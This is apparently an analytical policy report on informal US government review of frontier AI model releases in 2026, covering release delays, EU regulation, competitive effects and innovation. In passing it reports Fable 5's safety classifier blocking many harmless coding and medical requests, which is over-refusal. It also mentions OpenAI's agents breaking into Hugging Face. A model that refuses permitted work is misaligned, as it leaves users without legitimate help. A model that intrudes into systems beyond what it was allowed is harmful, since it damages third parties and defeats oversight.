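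*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept these promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws. A company scored a point for each question where its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Leaked information and press reports did not count, nor did anything published after December 31, 2024.

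The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had joined only in July 2024. The six companies that scored at least 60% all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company might guard its weights well and sensibly keep the details secret. Some of the 16 companies do little model development and had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also cannot tell whether a company changed its behavior because of its promise, since the company might have tested its models anyway. The study is therefore strong evidence that the public could not verify the promises, but weaker evidence that companies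 broke them.

A later case shows how vague wording helps a company delay. The commitments called for public reports on all new significant releases. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro but published its safety report only weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the Joint Commitment of September 2026 states no consequences for ignoring it.

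Some of the promises have become state law. California's disclosure law, SB 53, covers some of them, and in September 2026 the state also passed a law on audit standards. This roughly matches the 2023 text, in which the companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covered the same issues.

### The conditions that frontier AI meets

Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the cryptography scheme might not suit other fields. It depended on a small community of researchers who mostly worked together, a technically competent agency and very few papers that caused problems. The food consultations had some of the same advantages and a stronger law behind them.

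| Condition | Food consultations | Cryptography review | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few participants | About seven reviews a year | A few dozen researchers at first, many more later | A handful of leading developers, with open-weight models some months behind |
| Repeated dealings | Yes | Yes, for active researchers | Yes |
| A law in reserve | Approval of unsafe or unproven additives | Arms export rules of doubtful use against publication | Export controls that Congress did not design for this purpose |
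| Capable and trusted reviewers | Capable, with published guidance | Capable, but with an interest in weak codes | Capable at the NSA, underfunded at CAISI |
| Enough time | Up to three years | Review alongside the journal's | Weeks |

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition of repeated dealings, but it meets the condition of few participants only for now. The number of participants matters more for AI than it did for food, because one person who publishes a dangerous method of attack makes it available to everyone, while one developer who refuses a consultation puts only one unreviewed food on sale. Suppose each participant cooperates with probability r, independently of the others, and the review fails unless all n cooperate. The chance of success is then rⁿ. With r at 95%, three companies would all cooperate about 86% of the time, but 50 would do so only about 8% of the time. Cryptography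 moved from few participants toward many during the 1980s, and AI could do the same as developers of open-weight models catch up.

AI officials can make a more frightening legal threat than the FDA can, but theirs is less closely tied to safety. The legal standard for food is whether a substance is safe, which is also the subject of the FDA consultation, so a company can lower its legal risk by producing better data. By contrast, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with officials and was still subject to the export order. Such a threat may get companies to take part, but it gives them less reason to share unwelcome findings.

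VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. In the 1970s the NSA pressed IBM to shorten the keys of a planned encryption standard from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which made the code easier to break. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard, but Corrigan-Gibbs, citing documents declassified since, calls his statements misleading at best. Because the NSA breaks codes, it also has mixed motives when it asks companies to stop looking for weaknesses, though in December 2026 it publicly advised adopting stronger codes.

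AI most obviously fails to meet the condition that reviewers have enough time. The FDA could spend months debating a tomato because nobody expected a better one to appear in the meantime. The agency's practice of giving less scrutiny to products that resemble earlier ones might help AI reviewers, if they could tell when a modified model had gained a new ability.

Neither American review had to block much that people badly wanted to release. The NSA objected to 2 of the first 46 papers. When a food developer refused to supply data, the FDA usually closed the file with the data it had, and in the Xerox case the disputed paper reached 8,000 sites. The AI reviews are likely to face harder cases, because a model's most valuable abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can also be its most dangerous.

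## What government review has done to release dates

AI companies have waited days for government review, while a developer of engineered crops could wait three years for the FDA's letter. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late, and Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Delays in other cases are harder to measure. Without a published launch plan, an outsider can only count the days between a limited release and a general one, and the company may have chosen some or all of that gap itself.

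### The waits that can be counted

GPT-5.6 provides the clearest measurement of how long review delayed a release. Sam Altman wrote in a June 26 post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the limited preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on". The general launch followed 13 days later, on July 9. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI announced that date late on July 7. Officials had probably agreed by then, so the last two days look like ordinary preparation.

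Even 13 days may slightly overstate the delay caused by government review. In its statement on the preview, OpenAI also gave its own reason for a "phased release": benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. Altman's post is more specific about the plan, but OpenAI might have kept some customers waiting anyway.

The export order interrupted Fable 5's release rather than delaying it. Anthropic launched the model on June 9, and customers used it for three days before losing access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access returned on July 1, the day after the controls ended. Customers who reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised them only that it would move as quickly as possible. The model also came back slightly less useful, which a count of lost days does not capture.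 Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and warned that it would block harmless coding requests more often.

Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, after 14 days without it. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the others, including partners abroad. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

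Any delay from the earlier dispute over Mythos Preview is much harder to measure, because Anthropic had not published a date for expanding access. Officials objected to the expansion in late April, and Anthropic appears to have gone ahead with it before June 9, so the delay was between zero and about six weeks.

In the autumn, Google gave two models to limited groups 13 days before allowing wider access. Approved cybersecurity partners got Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, and Google opened it more widely on October 13, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). A similar group got Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, and general access followed on November 10, the day *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) was published.

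When Google announced Carbon, it said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing before release, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a summary of the announcement. But Google promised wide access only "as soon as possible", after it had gathered feedback and adjusted its guardrails, so the government's testing may account for all 13 days or for none. GPT-5.6, Argon and Carbon all took exactly 13 days. Perhaps a trial of about two weeks is becoming customary, but three cases could easily be a coincidence.

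| Model | Restriction or limited release | Wider access | Days | Planned date public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, expansion | Late April | Probably before June 9 | 0 to about 42 | No |
| Fable 5 | June 12 | July 1 | 19 | Already on sale |
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | June 26, some US organizations only | 14 | Already in use by partners |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 | Yes, June 26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13, government's part unknown | No |
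| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | November 10 | 13, government's part unknown | No |

These figures exclude any time officials had a model before anyone else did. The June order allows that period to last up to 30 days before the trusted partners get access. If Google had finished Carbon by September 28 and given officials the full 30 days, the total wait would have been 43 days. If officials instead tested the model while Google's engineers were still improving it, the early period did not delay the release.

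Two or three weeks is a large part of the time that a frontier model is its developer's newest. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 69 days after the planned launch of GPT-5.6, so the delay to GPT-5.6 took up about a fifth of the time before its successor arrived. The share was slightly larger for Fable 5, which customers were without for 19 of the about 84 days between its release and Anthropic's updated version at the start of September.

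### Delays under European law

Formal regulation has also delayed models, and there is systematic data on those delays. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared when models became available in the EU and the UK with when they became available in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

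Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Those are about 41 and 26 models, so the report's total of 68 cases evidently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine had other main causes, such as limited computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready, which leaves three without a clear explanation. Those 56 cases are about 7.5% of the 750 possible launches, counting each release once for each market.

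Data protection law caused most of the problems, especially over training on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video had more difficulty than text-only models. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 there were none for publicly released models. The researchers suggest this was because regulators had clarified the rules and the companies had become better at complying.

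The strongest models were seldom affected. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. Europeans had to wait once, for the Claude 3 Opus web app, which reached them 71 days after it reached Americans. That delay was nearly four times as long as the Fable 5 interruption, but European developers could build on Claude 3 Opus from the first day, while the export order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5.

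Attributing causes from public statements is risky. Companies have a reason to blame regulations they dislike and to keep quiet about products that were not ready, so the figure of 56 could be too high. It could also be too low, since a company might not disclose legal advice that led it to hold a model back.

Measuring delays against American release dates also misses delays that Americans share. If worries about European law made a company postpone a launch everywhere, the dataset would show no delay. It would also show none for GPT-5.6, because Americans waited for general access along with everyone else. Now that the US government is causing delays, a comparison with American dates cannot detect most of them, and anyone who repeats the study for late 2026 will also need planned release dates.

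The study provides little evidence about how the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, affects release dates, especially once companies can be fined for breaking it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they covered only the last ten months of an eight-year dataset, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the dataset ends. The researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had caused delays. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports their warning about this finding alongside the main result, that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, delayed releases.

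Neither law generally makes a developer wait for an official's permission before releasing a general-purpose model, so the European figures show how ordinary regulation affects release dates, not how formal licensing would. European law held back a minority of models, often for reasons related to personal data, and sometimes permanently. The American measures of 2026 held up the strongest models of two leading developers for two or three weeks, in most cases worldwide.

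### Have the gaps between releases grown?

Equal waits before general release leave the gaps between releases unchanged. Google's two autumn models, Argon and Carbon, each spent 13 days in limited release, so the gap between them was 28 days whether counted from the limited launches or the general ones. Gaps that grew after June would be more worrying than a single late launch.

The time between Google's releases got shorter. Gemini 4 Neon came out on November 18, three weeks after Carbon's limited launch and eight days after its general release (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a review by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, counts it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The previous winter, Google had taken about three months to follow Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

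The count of four models in seven weeks overstates the pace of improvement, because a developer can add releases by selling cheaper versions of what it already has. Carbon scored nine points above Argon on Artificial Analysis's index, a large step. Neon scored only one point above Carbon, and its main attraction was that it cost about 17% less per task.

Anthropic's pace of releasing its most capable generally available models hardly changed. It released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, followed by Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5 on June 9. Those three gaps total 124 days, or about 41 days each. Since then it has released Opus 5, which was out by August 9 judging from a post by Willison (2026), then the updated Fable, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was out by November 18, so these four gaps total at most 162 days. They also average about 41 days, or slightly less if Fable 5.2 came out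 earlier in the month.

OpenAI's releases slowed if measured from the planned launch of GPT-5.6. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to that planned launch, the company released a new numbered version every 54 days on average. GPT-6 Astra came 69 days after the planned launch, and only for a limited group, with wider access promised within days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company's cadence had "fallen off the breakneck pace" of its rivals. But Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6's actual release, which is close to the earlier average.

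One of the three leading developers sped up after June, one kept its pace, and one slowed slightly for reasons that, as far as outsiders can tell, had little to do with officials. This fits Chatham House's argument in July that restricting models just before release "doesn't control or slow down the frontier of development". The support is weak, because each company had only a handful of gaps between releases and the models differ greatly in importance. The dates also don't show how fast the companies would have moved without review. AI was helping developers write code and do research all year, so the gaps might otherwise have shrunk further.

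### Companies' own reasons for waiting

Suppose a company would be ready for a general launch on day c, and officials give their consent on day g. The company launches on whichever day comes later, so the delay caused by review is

max(0, g − c)

If Google's own tests of Carbon would have lasted ten days and officials took 13, review delayed the release by three days. If Google needed 13 days anyway, review caused no delay, even if officials would have refused an earlier launch. According to Altman's post, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 on the day of its preview, so the estimate of the delay for that model is more reliable than the others. For most models, the date the company would have been ready is not public, and several things can push it back.

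Apart from government review, the most important cause of delay is developers' own caution. In early August OpenAI paused parts of its work on its Astra model because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over such concerns. Altman said the company had promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

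Fortune (2026) reported that by September 1 the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused". OpenAI gave no original date, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact delay, but it was probably at least as long as the one officials had asked for in June. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model met the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which requires stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the limited launch.

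The two causes are hard to separate completely. A company that expects officials to object to a dangerous model may add safeguards before they ask, and will then describe the decision as its own. OpenAI gave the US government full access to Astra's hacking abilities along with its other early testers, so officials could at least examine them. Still, the company's threshold did not depend on the executive order, and it had plenty of reason to stop and check because its own agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

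By late November the caution had spread, at least among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and their views are not company policy. Some of them feared that executives would choose profit over safety. On the record, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had accepted delays in the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security. A delay at that stage pushes back the eventual release by weeks or months, but it can't be detected from the dates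 of previews and launches.

Some finished models never get a launch date. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an internal model called Model 2, which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and that it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Axios, 2026). Someone who knew only that Anthropic was holding back a stronger model might wrongly suspect a government veto.

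Computing power also limits releases, and a company short of chips has good reason to start with a few customers regardless of what officials think. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it also announced a very fast version of Sol running on Cerebras chips, and said only some customers would get it at first while the company added capacity. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers spend no more than half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and charged separately after that.

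Staged access also began before the executive order. GovAI's researchers count GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos among the models that companies gave only to selected users in early 2026. Google now runs such a scheme, called Fairwind, and OpenAI runs one called Daybreak. A trial with a few hundred professionals lets a company find out whether its safeguards block too much legitimate work. Anthropic learned this only after a wide launch. Customers complained so much about refusals by the first Fable 5 that the September update cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look prudent to governments and fast-growing to investors. Either aim could have changed when they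 launched a model.

Companies might also time a release to avoid review. A developer that expected a strict framework in August could rush a model out in July. This would shorten the gap between releases before the deadline and lengthen the next one, making review look more disruptive than it was. There is no good evidence that anyone did this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order and two months before the framework was ready, but it had tested the model with officials first. OpenAI also showed officials GPT-5.6 before its preview.

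Developers could also try to avoid review by releasing smaller upgrades. If officials look hardest at models with new abilities, a developer could release three modest upgrades instead of one big one and hope that none crossed the threshold. The time between its releases would shrink, and the higher number of releases would make the industry look faster. Neon, one point better than Carbon, fits this pattern, but Google had an ordinary commercial reason to sell a cheaper model. As long as the threshold is secret, a developer cannot be sure how small an upgrade must be to stay below it.

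## Which companies and countries gain or lose

A 13-day wait matters little to a developer whose competitors are waiting too, but it matters more if a competitor can use the time to catch up or if customers buy elsewhere in the meantime. In 2026, American officials showed the August framework to some companies but not others, and they let some customers use new models weeks before the rest.

### Companies that know the rules

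Smaller developers mostly had to learn about the framework from the press. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left these developers and open-source companies out of the discussions.

Even the companies that attended the August 4 briefing heard no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" capabilities or of a national security risk, according to Axios. They did learn that officials wanted models that were nearly ready for release. Companies would have to keep the models in high-security environments during the 30-day review and keep detailed logs of who used them. Employee access would be limited, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to include the developer's own staff.

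A company that knows the review requires a secure facility can prepare while it is still training a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each spend $20 million a month and will each finish a model on October 1, and that the facility takes two months to build. One developer learns of the requirement at a briefing and starts building in August. It submits its model on October 1 and waits one month for the review, which costs it $20 million. The other learns of the requirement on October 1, builds until December and then waits a month for the review, at a total cost of $60 million. The review is equally strict for both, so the extra $40 million comes entirely from learning of the requirement late. An expense of that size could bankrupt a startup that relies on investors' money.

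The executive order narrows this gap a little by calling for a process through which developers can ask whether a model is covered. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably never need to ask. The gap therefore matters most to developers that are about to reach the frontier with a closed model and were not invited to the briefing. These developers are few, but they are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

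Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology organized the letter, whose signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute generally want less regulation, while Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress want more. The signatories accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

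The letter warns that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, but it names no company that secrecy has hurt, and no AI developer signed it. Small developers may have kept quiet for fear of annoying officials whose approval they might need, or the harm may not have happened yet. The argument about entry costs makes sense, but no documented case supports it so far.

### Customers that get models first

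By mid-July, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak reportedly needed officials' approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report that cited two unnamed sources.

Early access is supposed to help partners repair their systems before attackers get similar tools, but it also has commercial value. A company that sells software for finding security flaws and joined Project Glasswing when Anthropic announced it on April 7 had 63 days to redesign its product around the new abilities and sign up customers before a competitor outside the project got Fable 5, the public version, on June 9. The competitor may never catch up completely, because Anthropic built guardrails into Fable 5 that restrict hacking. GPT-5.6's partners had only 13 days, too short to develop much but long enough to have an updated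 product ready on launch day.

Anthropic created this advantage before officials were involved, when it chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Some of them, including Google and Microsoft, compete with Anthropic in AI. Official approval makes the advantage harder to challenge. In April, a bank that Anthropic had left out could try to persuade the company to include it, but by July the bank apparently also had to satisfy officials, without knowing their criteria.

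Nobody has measured how much the partners gained. A good study would compare them with similar companies that applied and were refused, but the government is withholding the names. It is also unclear whether allied governments can become trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment on this and that Britain did not respond.

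### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework reportedly covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) expects these to include the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part, because their models may fall short of the threshold. Nvidia's open-weight models are exempt regardless of their abilities. According to Axios, the text also explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release.

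The White House gave no public reason for the exemption, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so reviewing them would achieve little. The administration also wants American companies to offer an alternative to China's cheap open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build up American open-source AI.

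The argument about safeguards is weak. If anything, a test before release is more valuable for an open model, because a company can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Competition with China is a more convincing explanation. Lobbying may have helped too, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two Cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing.

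The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework later, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds that open models might face review if their abilities improve sharply.

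Until then, a developer can avoid review by publishing its model's weights, but few companies that sell access to their models would want to. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a closed model, and review would cost it $100 million. Publishing the weights pays only if the developer can still earn more than $900 million from the open version, for example by running the model for customers who don't want to do it themselves. The exemption should sway only companies that were already close to publishing their weights. It is most useful to a company like Nvidia, which sells chips and benefits when more people run AI models of any kind.

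Staying just below the threshold is another way to avoid review. A leading developer would lose customers by releasing a weaker model, but a company slightly behind the leaders may be below the threshold anyway. How long it stays there depends on whether the threshold is a fixed score or rises as the best models improve. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best available, the threshold rises, and a developer that is always six months behind might never face review. It could release a closed model with all the hacking abilities that Fable 5 had in June without review. That would help competition but make little sense as a security policy.

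### Companies close behind the leaders

Review may help companies that are behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the nearest unreviewed competitor is 90 days behind, a 13-day delay cuts the leader's advantage by about a seventh, to 77 days. Critics who say informal licensing protects the largest companies have to weigh this loss against the benefits those companies get from knowing the rules and choosing partners early.

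Some open-source developers nevertheless fear the exemption, because customers might prefer closed models that count as "government-approved", they told Nolan. A hospital, for example, might well pay more for a model that officials had examined.

So far there is little sign that buyers think this way. The government does not publish a list of the models it has reviewed, so buyers have to rely on developers' statements, such as Google's announcement that it was taking part in testing for Gemini 4 Carbon. Official testing also did not protect Fable 5's customers from losing the model.

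### What foreign customers did after June 12

Chinese developers would not have submitted their models for review in any case. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks that its exemption for open models could still help Chinese companies. But the exemption also lets American open-weight developers compete with them without delay. Chinese companies could gain more from restrictions on closed American models if these make foreign customers look elsewhere.

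The best public usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, uses these data to track, through June, each vendor's share of tokens, the word fragments that models process. In the table below, the row for Chinese vendors is the sum of the five that the post lists: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

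| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens (trillions) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese vendors together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

According to the post, GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points Anthropic lost after its peak. Measuring from the peak probably overstates the effect of the export order, because the peak came in the week Anthropic launched Fable 5, when many developers would have been trying the new model. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points. Its traffic grew by about 23%, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, while the whole marketplace grew by a third.

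Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would have attracted users even if Fable 5 had still been available. The post's daily counts for the older GLM-5.1 imply a starting share of nearly 2% rather than zero. Token counts also overstate how much work GLM-5.2 is doing. In one comparison it used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 needed 16,000, so the same work would show up as more than twice the traffic.

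The combined share of the five Chinese vendors hardly changed. The share of vendors outside the list grew from almost nothing to about 5%, and some of them may be Chinese, so the total Chinese share may have risen slightly. But developers seem to have switched mainly from one Chinese model to another.

Chinese models were gaining long before June. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* dates the surge to March. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 60% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) attributes the shift to price and performance, which fits the timing much better than a fear of losing access to American models. Such fear can't explain most of the shift, because the shift began before anyone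 had lost access and American companies had the least to fear from a ban on foreigners. OpenRouter is a poor guide to large customers, many of which buy directly from developers or through cloud companies.

Surveys show that businesses worry about depending on American technology more than they act on it. TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reported in August that three in four European businesses feared losing American technology as much as a ransomware attack. The question covered American technology in general, and a business that fears losing a supplier may still keep it. CUDO Compute, a cloud company, found that 46% of British organizations felt pushed by geopolitical instability to keep AI work in their home markets, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, cites these figures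 to show how limited interest in independence had been before the shutdown.

European companies had sometimes waited for American models because of European data protection law, but they had not before lost a model they were already using. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States might cut them off, and that they had no alternative ready. Anthropic's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, so the company could lose some customers there and still grow quickly.

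Some large companies were already spreading their risk across suppliers. At a Paris trade fair in June, Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to Sun Media's summary of foreign press reports, *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026). Siemens runs models from DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside Nvidia's. Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own computers to buying a painting in China and taking it home, since the model sends no data back. The companies almost certainly built these systems before the order, which was only a week old, but it gave them a good reason to keep them.

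The larger claims about countries are still predictions. Ifri's *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies* quotes the researcher Mathilde Velliet, who expects the French developer Mistral to benefit "in the long run". Mistral's selling point is that customers can run its open-weight models on their own machines, where no foreign government can switch them off. The Next Web says the shutdown turned this into "a procurement argument" but gives no sales figures. RUSI expects developing countries to rely more on open models, including Chinese ones. It notes that Singapore's national AI program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. Both examples support the view that China can gain customers, but they don't show that it gained any because of the June order.

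Signed contracts would be better evidence that customers are changing suppliers than OpenRouter traffic or surveys. Large companies often take months to switch, so a real shift might not appear until 2027. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before its shutdown, which is too short for most businesses to come to depend on it. A second shutdown would do much more damage if it affected a model that thousands of foreign companies had used for a year.

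### Whether officials favored OpenAI over Anthropic

In June, officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. Anthropic received a legal order and had to withdraw two models that people were already using, while OpenAI received only a request, which came before its launch.

There are reasons to suspect that officials were biased against Anthropic. Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and in August a federal judge found that officials had retaliated against it in the separate dispute over its Pentagon contract. The jailbreak that prompted the export order reportedly also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but officials took no action against that model. This is the most direct comparison available, but GPT-5.5 was the less capable model. Jailbreaking it would give an attacker less help, so officials could reasonably have worried more about Fable 5.

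The companies also behaved differently. Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause its release, whereas OpenAI agreed to limit its own. Because Anthropic was also on bad terms with the White House and OpenAI was on better terms, outsiders would need other cases to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the relationship. If a company that the White House liked refused a request and kept its model on the market, that would be strong evidence of bias. If that company instead received an export order within days, Anthropic's treatment would look more like the usual consequence of refusing.

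Inexperience is another possible explanation. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration quoted by PYMNTS, says officials had done no preparatory work and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system". They may have used export controls on June 12 because they had nothing better, seen the disruption, and decided to approach OpenAI earlier and more gently two weeks later. By July they were reportedly approving partner lists for both companies, which suggests the difference in treatment had narrowed.

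A fair test for bias against Anthropic would compare review times for models with similar scores on the government's benchmark. A single pair of models would show little, because Anthropic's would wait longer half the time even if officials were unbiased. But the chance that five Anthropic models would all wait longer than five matched models from competitors by luck alone is 1 in 252. The developers will probably release that many models within a year or so, but the government keeps the scores and review times secret.

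## Whether informal licensing slows innovation itself

A late release hurts everyone waiting for the model, but it slows innovation only if developers then improve their models more slowly or other companies build fewer useful products with them. After OpenAI's limited preview in June, RANE, the risk analysis firm that owns Stratfor, warned that the government's limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

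### From a late release to slower research

Developers pay for research partly out of sales. A company that sells its best model for fewer weeks can afford fewer chips and researchers for the next one.

Developers also learn from their customers. In his June essay *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball argues that nobody can work out good safeguards by thought alone, just as nobody could have designed the cybersecurity industry when software was new. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports his argument. Customers' complaints led the company to loosen the model's safeguards, and the 19-day shutdown presumably delayed that change. A developer can learn from a trial with 20 partners, but mostly about customers similar to them.

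Other companies need access too. Ball cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that an economy benefits from a general-purpose technology only when its use spreads widely. Ball expects new companies, organized around AI from the start, to find uses that existing ones would miss. Getting a model two weeks late delays a startup's experiments by two weeks, but if officials permanently limit the model to approved organizations, a startup without approval can never run them.

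While a developer waits for consent to release a model, its researchers can still use the model to write code, run experiments and train its successor. Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Model 2, which the company never planned to sell. The developer may even have more computing power for research during the wait, because it does not yet have to run the new model for millions of customers. That gain is small if customers keep using the old model.

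Public releases are a poor guide to the pace of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration visible. Informal licensing could widen the gap between the models developers have and the ones everyone else can use. Developers would then gain new capabilities as quickly as before, but useful products would arrive more slowly.

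### Ball's payback window

Ball worries that delays reduce developers' revenue. He says developers recover "a significant fraction" of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so a delay cuts into that period.

The size of the loss depends on what ends the period. In a hypothetical case, the period would last 112 days and end on a fixed date, when a competitor launches an equally good model. A developer that launches 13 days late has 99 days left, a loss of 13/112, or about 12%.

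If officials also hold back the competitor's model for 13 days, the window closes 13 days later and still lasts 112 days. More generally, the share of the window that a developer loses is

(d − r) / W

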